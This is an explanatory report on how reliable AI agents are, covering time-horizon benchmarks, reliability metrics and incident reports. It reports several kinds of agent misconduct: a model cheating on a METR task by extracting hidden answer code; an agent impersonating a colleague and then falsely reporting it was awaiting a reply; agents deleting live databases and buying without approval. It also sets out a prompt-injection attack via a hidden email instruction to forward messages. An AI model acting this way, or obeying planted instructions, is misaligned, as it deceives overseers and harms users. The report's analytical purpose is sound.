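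Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Picking out a certain type of file takes three seconds, for example, and making a program for testing financial trades run much faster takes eight hours. The researchers collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and had each agent try each task about eight times. They then fitted a curve for each agent:

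$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five, was four to six times shorter.

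METR has since enlarged the test to 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file, to which the last column adds the ratio between the two horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
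| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The threshold can change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, though, and could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours.

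A horizon describes the difficulty of tasks an agent can handle, not how long the agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The best models are nearly too capable for the test to measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. As of October 2026, its data file had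 no horizons for newer leading models.

### A half-life for agents

A 50% horizon gives an agent's success rate at only one length. To predict the rest, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, which means the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Success then halves with each further horizon length, just as a radioactive material decays by half with each half-life:

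$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

Here $t_p$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability $p$. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would complete 25% of 20-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take $10 \times 0.322 = 3.2$ hours, and 99% of tasks that take $10 \times 0.0145 = 0.145$ hours, or about 9 minutes.

This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. It follows if a task is a chain of small subtasks and failing any one of them ends the attempt. Ord took the model's good fit to METR's early data as indirect evidence that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

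Later figures fit less well. With a constant hazard, every agent's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but the ratios in the table run from 4.3 to 10.3. Hamilton (2026) tested the idea more formally with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale $\lambda$ stretches or shrinks the curve, and $\kappa$ sets its shape. The hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is smaller. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant. The difference matters a great deal for an agent with a 10-hour horizon:

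| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard ($\kappa = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Task length at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

If the hazard, or the chance of failing at the next step, falls as a task goes on, more of the failures come early. Agents are more likely to complete very long tasks than they would be with a constant hazard, but near-certain success is much harder to reach.

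Hamilton's Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's own curve, doing better for seven models and worse for seven. But the two differ widely at high success rates, and Ord points out that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even 100 successes in a row wouldn't establish 99% reliability, since an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of such a streak.

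### Does the risk really fall during a task?

Hamilton reads the falling hazard rate as a sign that agents get better as they work through a task. But Ord had warned in 2025 that the rate can also fall because some tasks are harder than others.

Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. Over 100 steps, it completes 90% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones, or 52% on average. If the hazard were constant, it would complete $0.52^2 = 27\%$ of tasks over 200 steps, but it actually completes 42%, because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. The hazard seems to fall even though the error rate per step stays the same on each kind of task.

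METR found such a mixture when a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that succeeds half the time overall may therefore always succeed or always fail on a particular task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's can't rule out a hazard that rises during a task, however precise the data. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found signs of a rising hazard in several leading models. But on the newer set of tasks, none of these models showed it clearly when Zhao included only tasks that people had actually timed. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one.

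Zhao tested that assumption by having the model Qwen3-8B work through chains of 24 or 48 arithmetic steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when 24 more followed. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the drop with Qwen3-8B and about half of it with gpt-oss-20b.

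These were small models working without tools, but the result shows a weakness in the compounding formula. If $p$ falls as the task gets longer, a success rate measured on short tasks will lead to overestimates of success on long ones. Zhao also found a partial remedy. When Qwen was given the correct result of step 24 and did the rest as a new task, its error rate fell back to the short-task level. For an agent, that would mean dividing the work at points where a person or a program can verify the result so far.

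In tests, agents also succeed less often when the task or the history around it is longer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites work in which web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of their goal or got stuck in loops. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), which covers 120 tasks in six families, reports that the average success of eight models fell by 43 points from the shortest tasks in a family to the longest. The longest tasks may also be harder in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that length was the cause.

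Strong evidence shows that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but it doesn't establish a single formula for the increase. An agent's measured 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is a better basis for planning than an extrapolation from short tasks or from the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon.

### What autonomy adds

Autonomy makes reliability more important even when the task involves no more work. An agent that watches an optician's calendar all day does little work, but it runs unsupervised the whole time.

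The most direct effect of autonomy is to remove the person who would fix some of the agent's errors. The calculation above is the same whether the agent or a person fixes them. If a person watching the screen catches nine in ten errors, leaving the same agent unattended lowers the chance of completing 100 steps from 90% to 37%.

People also take longer to notice errors in longer tasks. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. Most of these runs were short, but if the same proportions held in a ten-hour run, an error made just before the two-hour mark would become visible almost seven hours later. By then, the agent might have based most of its work on that error.

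Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated company, where some code was stored. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person watching could have stepped in when the agent renamed the account. Restarting the agent from an earlier point wouldn't have restored the account's name.

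Failures also add up when an agent does many separate tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because each can succeed or fail without affecting the others, but an agent that succeeds 98% of the time still fails 200 of 10,000 tasks. The success rate alone doesn't show which tasks failed, and the failures may share a cause, such as a refund rule that the agent misreads the same way every time. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring failures per unit of use, such as per task, hour or tool call. They also count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. If the agent flagged 150 of its 200 failures, only 50 would go unnoticed.

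How reliable an agent has to be therefore depends on whether anyone reviews its work. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes ten minutes. With 50% success, the person spends an average of

$$10 + 0.5 \times 120 = 70 \text{ minutes}$$

per task instead of 120. The agent saves time as long as it succeeds more than about 8% of the time, provided that the check catches every failure and that failed attempts do no harm. A search for a short answer with a good source can meet these conditions, and so can a code change that a person tests before using it. For such work, the 50% horizon is a useful guide.

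A quick look at the result may not catch an error. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. Carefully checking 10,000 results at three minutes each takes 500 hours, so a company may check only a sample or nothing at all.

When nobody reviews the result, every failure that the agent doesn't report reaches a customer, a company's records or another program. Many uses without review need a success rate of 99% or more. METR publishes no time horizon for that level of reliability, and the fitted curves give horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

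## Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Reliability has improved since 2024, but by most measures less than accuracy has. The most detailed evidence comes from a Princeton University team that tested 15 models repeatedly and under deliberately disturbed conditions. A separate test of office work is more encouraging, since harmful mistakes in that test have become rare. The two results can both be right because they measure different things. However, the Princeton scores depend on accuracy more than the team claims.

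### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They divide it into four dimensions, with twelve metrics that each run from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | A reliable agent | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
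| Robustness | Keeps its success rate when conditions change slightly | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Reports a confidence that matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | Rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

To measure outcome consistency, the team runs each task several times and records the share of runs that succeed, $p$. The task then scores

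$$(2p - 1)^2,$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs gets $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and its runs are independent. The chances that at least one of five runs succeeds, and that all five do, are

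$$1 - 0.2^5 = 99.97\%, \qquad 0.8^5 = 33\%.$$

Researchers call these figures pass@5 and pass^5. The pass@5 of 99.97% is relevant to a user who can recognise a good result and retry. If the agent is instead left to do the same job every weekday, only one week in three will pass without a failure. Another agent with the same accuracy might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 80%, and its outcome consistency would be 1.

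An agent's average pass rate can rise because the agent becomes more consistent. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average pass rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of tasks it could solve in at least one of many attempts stayed about the same, while its estimated rate of repeated success rose. Training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

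The Princeton team corrected its consistency formula after the first version of the paper. The original formula gave a task 0 whenever its five runs disagreed, whether the agent had succeeded four times or three, so the score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on that first version, reported scores of 30% to 75%. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker score between 55% and 87%, though newer models and repairs to GAIA may account for part of the rise.

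Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If rewording the instructions lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75. For safety, the team multiplies how often the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that breaks rules in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95.

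The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the team asks the agent how confident it is that it succeeded, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how well these figures match the success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton University's *Methodology* page counts a tie as half, so an agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5. The Brier score covers both. If $c_i$ is the confidence on task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

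$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose two agents each complete seven of ten tasks. One reports 70% confidence on each task. The other reports 95% confidence on the tasks it completes and 85% on the tasks it fails.

| | Always reports 70% | Reports 95% or 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.78 |

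The second agent is overconfident but much more useful, since a user who accepts only results above 90% gets seven right and none wrong. The first agent gives all ten results the same confidence, so the user can't tell which three to check. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a failure to separate right results from wrong ones. If results marked 85% turn out to be failures, software can relabel them, but it can't do this when every result has the same number. Yet the first agent has the slightly higher Brier score, which is the only predictability metric in the overall score.

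### Fifteen models on two tests

The team tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One test was the 165-question GAIA, with the leaked answers removed after the audit described earlier.

The other was *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to move to an earlier flight. The agent talks with the customer, looks up and changes records through tools, and must follow the company's written policies. It passes only if the database ends in the correct state, so an agent that is polite but books the wrong flight fails. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

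Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. For models that allow it, the team set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness. Further runs used reworded instructions, faulty tools, or records with different field names and date formats. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and judged whether an agent had broken a rule.

Two models released 21 months apart show the pattern on τ-bench. The figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

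| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 is three times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku but hardly more consistent. Claude 3 Haiku scores well on consistency largely because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Calibration and rule-following have improved most clearly.

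### What improved and what didn't

Across all 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found small overall gains in reliability over two years, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. They suggest that an agent behaves more steadily with a fixed set of tools and a simulated customer than with the whole web to search.

Consistency improved little. Agents used similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied their order. The cost of repeating a GAIA question was also hard to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

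Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent (79.2%) had the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57. That agent could estimate its overall success rate fairly well but could barely tell which of its answers were wrong. On τ-bench, discrimination rose in newer models, but for most of them, keeping only high-confidence results was still no better than keeping results at random.

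Most agents coped with tool faults and changed formats, but rewording the questions lowered their accuracy more. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy when the questions were rewritten the way a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations and missing punctuation. Some of this loss may have occurred because the rewording slightly changed what was being asked. In one published example, a question about "the most recent census data available" became one about "recent census data". An agent that followed the new wording could be marked wrong under a strict answer key.

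Newer models broke far fewer rules in the customer service test. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, and two Gemini models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. In late November 2026, the tracker still covered only these 15 models, the newest from May, so it leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, the Fable models and GPT-6 and can't show whether the gap has since narrowed.

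*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the finding on a different test, in which five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, had to reproduce results from scientific papers by running the original code. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. But the agents passed 93% of the time while reporting an average confidence of only 32.1%, and no agent's confidence separated its successes from its failures better than chance. The agents seem to have judged their work by how smoothly it went, since their confidence fell as more commands produced errors, even though these errors had no relation to whether the task succeeded. All six researchers behind the Princeton study also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent check.

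### Fewer harmful mistakes in office work

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports much faster progress. WorkBench has 690 tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records, website statistics and a project board. A typical task is to check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting. A program compares the final state of the records with the correct state, so it can detect side effects such as an email to the wrong person.

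In March 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks and caused harmful side effects in 26%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and caused them in 1.9%. Part of the rise in completion comes from a fairer test. When Styles and Miller scored GPT-4 on both the old and the corrected tasks, the corrections alone raised its result from 49% to 57%. They also replaced the harness that had caused many of the early formatting errors. GPT-4-turbo, run under the new conditions, gives a better starting point:

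| Model | Completed | Harmful side effects | Share of failures that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original test) | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 61.3% | 22.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 16.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 81% |

Side effects still fell by more than 90% between GPT-4-turbo and Fable 5. But the tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller therefore treat the improvement as an upper bound. They also note that a real inbox is far messier than the simulated one.

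The last column, calculated from their figures, contradicts their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Fable 5 failed 16 tasks and did harm in 13 of them. Harm is now rare because these agents seldom fail, but when they do, they are more likely to do damage than GPT-4 was. This makes some sense, since an agent that gives up or can't format a request does no harm, and newer agents seldom fail that way. In one of the remaining failures, the agent booked a meeting about a colleague's overdue work when the colleague had tasks due that day but none overdue.

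### How both results can hold

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues describe accuracy as the rate of failures and reliability as their nature. On WorkBench, the failure rate has fallen steeply, but the share of failures that did harm has not improved. The results provide little other information about the nature of the failures, because each model attempted each task once, with fixed wording and working tools, and was not asked how confident it was.

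The two studies largely agree on safety. The Princeton team also found far fewer violations in recent models, but the overall reliability score doesn't include them. The type of task also matters. The Princeton team found moderate gains on τ-bench, which, like WorkBench, is a closed environment with a fixed set of tools. Progress was weakest on GAIA, and WorkBench has no equivalent to its tasks.

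Accuracy near 100% also forces some kinds of reliability up. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$, apart from chance variation between runs. At 60% accuracy that minimum is 0.04, so agents can differ enormously. At Fable 5's 97.7% it is

$$(2 \times 0.977 - 1)^2 = 0.91,$$

and all five of five runs would succeed on at least 88% of tasks, however the failures were distributed. Side effects have a similar limit, because an agent that fails 2.3% of tasks can't do harm in more than 2.3%.

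The Princeton team accepts that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent and predictable, but thinks such an agent is a long way off. In its essay, the team estimates that an agent doing high-stakes work unsupervised would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. Even on a simplified test with public answers, Fable 5 fails more than 20 times as often as 99.9% accuracy would allow.

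### Do the scores really leave accuracy out?

The Princeton team designed its metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the published scores suggest that this only partly worked. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92. By dimension, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

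Most of this comes from the Brier score. Suppose an agent reports 100% confidence on every task. Its successes add nothing to the sum in the formula and each failure adds 1, so its Brier score equals its accuracy. If its accuracy improves from 50% to 80%, its predictability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though it is no better at recognizing which tasks it will fail. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an overall reliability of 0.69 and the most accurate has 0.85, and about four-fifths of that difference comes from predictability.

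An agent can also score high on consistency by failing steadily. On GAIA, the agent with 12.9% accuracy and the one with 79.2% have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. An agent that improves from failing almost every task to succeeding at some will usually become less consistent. The lower score describes its behaviour accurately, but few users would prefer the earlier version.

The overall score also has little room for large gains because robustness, which makes up a third of it, already averages 0.93, and even the weakest agent scores 0.84. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new papers, objected that equal weights suit few real uses and that related metrics may count the same quality twice. In the essay, the team concedes that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect the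 step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

The claim that overall reliability lags behind accuracy therefore depends partly on how the team built the score. The results for single metrics are more convincing. Discrimination doesn't necessarily rise with accuracy, and on GAIA it has stagnated. Accuracy is also a poor guide to differences in reliability among the leading agents. The six most accurate agents range from 66.5% to 80.0% in accuracy, and the most reliable of them ranks fourth.

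### Are varied paths a fault?

A third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time it succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a company can audit a process more easily if it doesn't keep changing, and that new sequences of actions can fail in new ways. They acknowledge that an agent that can try several approaches may cope better with obstacles, and they let users leave this metric out. Leaving it out would raise the most accurate agent's overall reliability only from 0.85 to 0.86.

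Nadgir and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses, which led it to work in different ways. Its accuracy was 82.1% in both, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It would have solved all 39 with the best of three harnesses for each task. Varied approaches can therefore be valuable if there is a way to pick the right one for each task.

But some paths were clearly worse than others. When agents hit an error in a paper's code, they succeeded 95.2% of the time if they found and fixed the cause, compared with 67.8% if they rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was just as wide on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both. An agent that switches between these approaches from one run to the next is therefore unreliable in a way that affects its chance of success.

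For web agents, the order of actions matters most around steps that are hard to undo. An agent booking an eye test can compare branches before dates on one run and dates before branches on the next without harm. But if it sometimes clicks "Confirm" before checking the day, that variation is a fault even when the booking turns out right. The Princeton metric doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it counts how many actions differ regardless of what they do.

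### When the website fails

An older study, *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025), casts doubt on the high scores for coping with faults. It placed a proxy, a program that relays internet traffic, between web agents and the sites they used. The proxy could imitate a lost connection or a server error without changing the agent or the site. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. A second round added an instruction to refresh the page after such errors.

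| Success rate | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

WebArena and REAL use copies of websites, and WebVoyager uses live ones. When it encountered network errors, the WebArena agent stopped after an average of 3.2 steps instead of 12.6 and usually reported that the task was impossible, where a person would probably have reloaded the page. Adding one instruction almost removed the problem on WebVoyager, but on WebArena it recovered only about two-fifths of the loss from network errors and half of the loss from server errors. It didn't help with network errors on REAL.

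GPT-4o dates from 2024 and did badly on two of the tests even without faults, so these numbers don't describe current agents. But newer models can't fully explain the Princeton team's better results, because Claude 3 Haiku is older than GPT-4o and got a perfect score for tool faults on τ-bench.

The Princeton test was also much milder. Faults strike 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode, the program that injects them then makes up to three attempts to recover, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent receives an error only if all three fail:

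$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

of calls. In a run with 20 calls, about two agents in three would never encounter a fault. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only some of what agents face in use. A near-perfect score on this test is weak evidence that an agent can handle a failing website.

### Voting over repeated runs

One way to get steadier results from an unsteady agent is to run it several times and take the majority answer. If each of five independent runs is right with probability 0.8, at least three are right with probability

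$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.8^i\,0.2^{5-i} = 94\%.$$

Under the same assumptions, voting raises a 60% success rate to 68% but lowers a 40% rate to 32%, because the majority is then usually wrong.

The gain from 80% to 94% assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that it always succeeds on 70% of tasks, always fails on 10%, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is still 80%, but voting doesn't raise it. Voting can't change the result on tasks where every run has the same outcome, and on the others the majority is right half the time, the same as a single run.

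The most accurate agent on GAIA seems closer to this second case. If it had an 80% chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency over five runs would average about 0.49. It scored 0.84, which is what the mixture above would give. Other mixtures also fit that score, but if a right answer needs three of the five votes, voting would raise accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points in any of them. Voting could help more if wrong answers were so scattered that two matching right answers won, or if a higher temperature made the runs more varied.

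Agreement between runs can also indicate confidence, which is useful when the agent's own confidence estimates are poor. A company could accept unanimous answers and send the rest to a person. But an agent that misreads a question the same way every time will also give unanimous answers. In the mixture above, if the agent repeats the same mistake on the tasks it always fails, about 13% of its unanimous answers are wrong. Using several agents instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes, and Pan and colleagues warn against assuming that agents built on the same model will make different mistakes.

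Five runs cost about five times as much as one, which for Claude Fable 5 on WorkBench would be roughly $1.78 per task instead of 36 cents, though the runs can happen at the same time. Votes are also harder to count for long reports than for short answers, because no two reports will match. The vote also has to come before any lasting action. For example, five agents can each propose a time for an eye test and a program can book the most popular one, but if each agent clicks "Confirm" itself, the user will have several bookings to cancel.

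## What harm can an agent do when it acts wrongly?

In 2025 and 2026, agents that acted wrongly deleted a company's data, spent their users' money, exposed private information and broke into other people's computers. An agent can cause such harm by making a mistake, by following instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads, or by going beyond what anyone authorised it to do. Newer models mostly do better on tests of all three, but people are also giving agents more work and wider access.

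### Honest mistakes

Two cases from 2025 became standard examples. In February, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without his approval. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze, despite instructions to change nothing.

Newer models have had similar accidents. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had been doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The outage lasted 30 hours. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports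 that PocketOS later got its data back.

The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting company's interface let a single request delete the data without confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the agent had credentials that also worked outside the staging environment.

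In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test copy, and backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

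These are press reports, some based on one person's account, and they don't show how common such accidents are. But in each case the agent was able to destroy live data, and in at least two it was supposed to be working on a copy.

Smaller mistakes are less likely to make the news. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues) tested eight models on 200 security and privacy tasks on 28 live websites, such as rejecting cookies or ending old login sessions. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 82.5% of the tasks without being told where to find the right setting. When asked to sign out of Pinterest, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the account.

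Many of the models failed more than 45% of tasks involving a toggle, a switch with two positions. They also tended to act even when the setting was already correct. If a user asks an agent to turn off marketing cookies that are already off, one click turns them on, and the user may never find out.

The organisation that runs an agent may also be held responsible for the agent's mistakes. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian ruling that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

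### Instructions planted by someone else

In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to send a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks the agent only to summarise the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent also forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to pick a victim.

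The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request, the harness's instructions and everything the tools have returned as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label a passage as the content of a web page, but the label is only more text. Training can make the model less likely to obey commands in such passages, though it may still obey them.

Most ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. If a customer types "cancel all orders" into the name field of a well-built online shop, the shop treats the text as a name. An agent that summarises emails has to interpret what they say, so it can't separate commands from data in the same way. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

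The potential harm depends on what the agent can do. A planted instruction can cause a search agent that can read only public pages to give a wrong answer. An agent that can also read private messages and send email can leak those messages.

### How often planted instructions work

The published success rates of attacks on browser agents vary widely, mainly with the safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In July, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in its own software.

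Older figures come from different tests. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The attacks have changed since then, so the higher rates in 2026 don't show that models got worse.

A low rate per attempt can also hide a high risk from a persistent attacker. Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a computer through its screen, fell to 17.8% of single attempts without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten would have been enough to reach

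$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{10} \approx 86\%.$$

Some situations must therefore be easy to attack and others very hard, so an average says little about any one of them.

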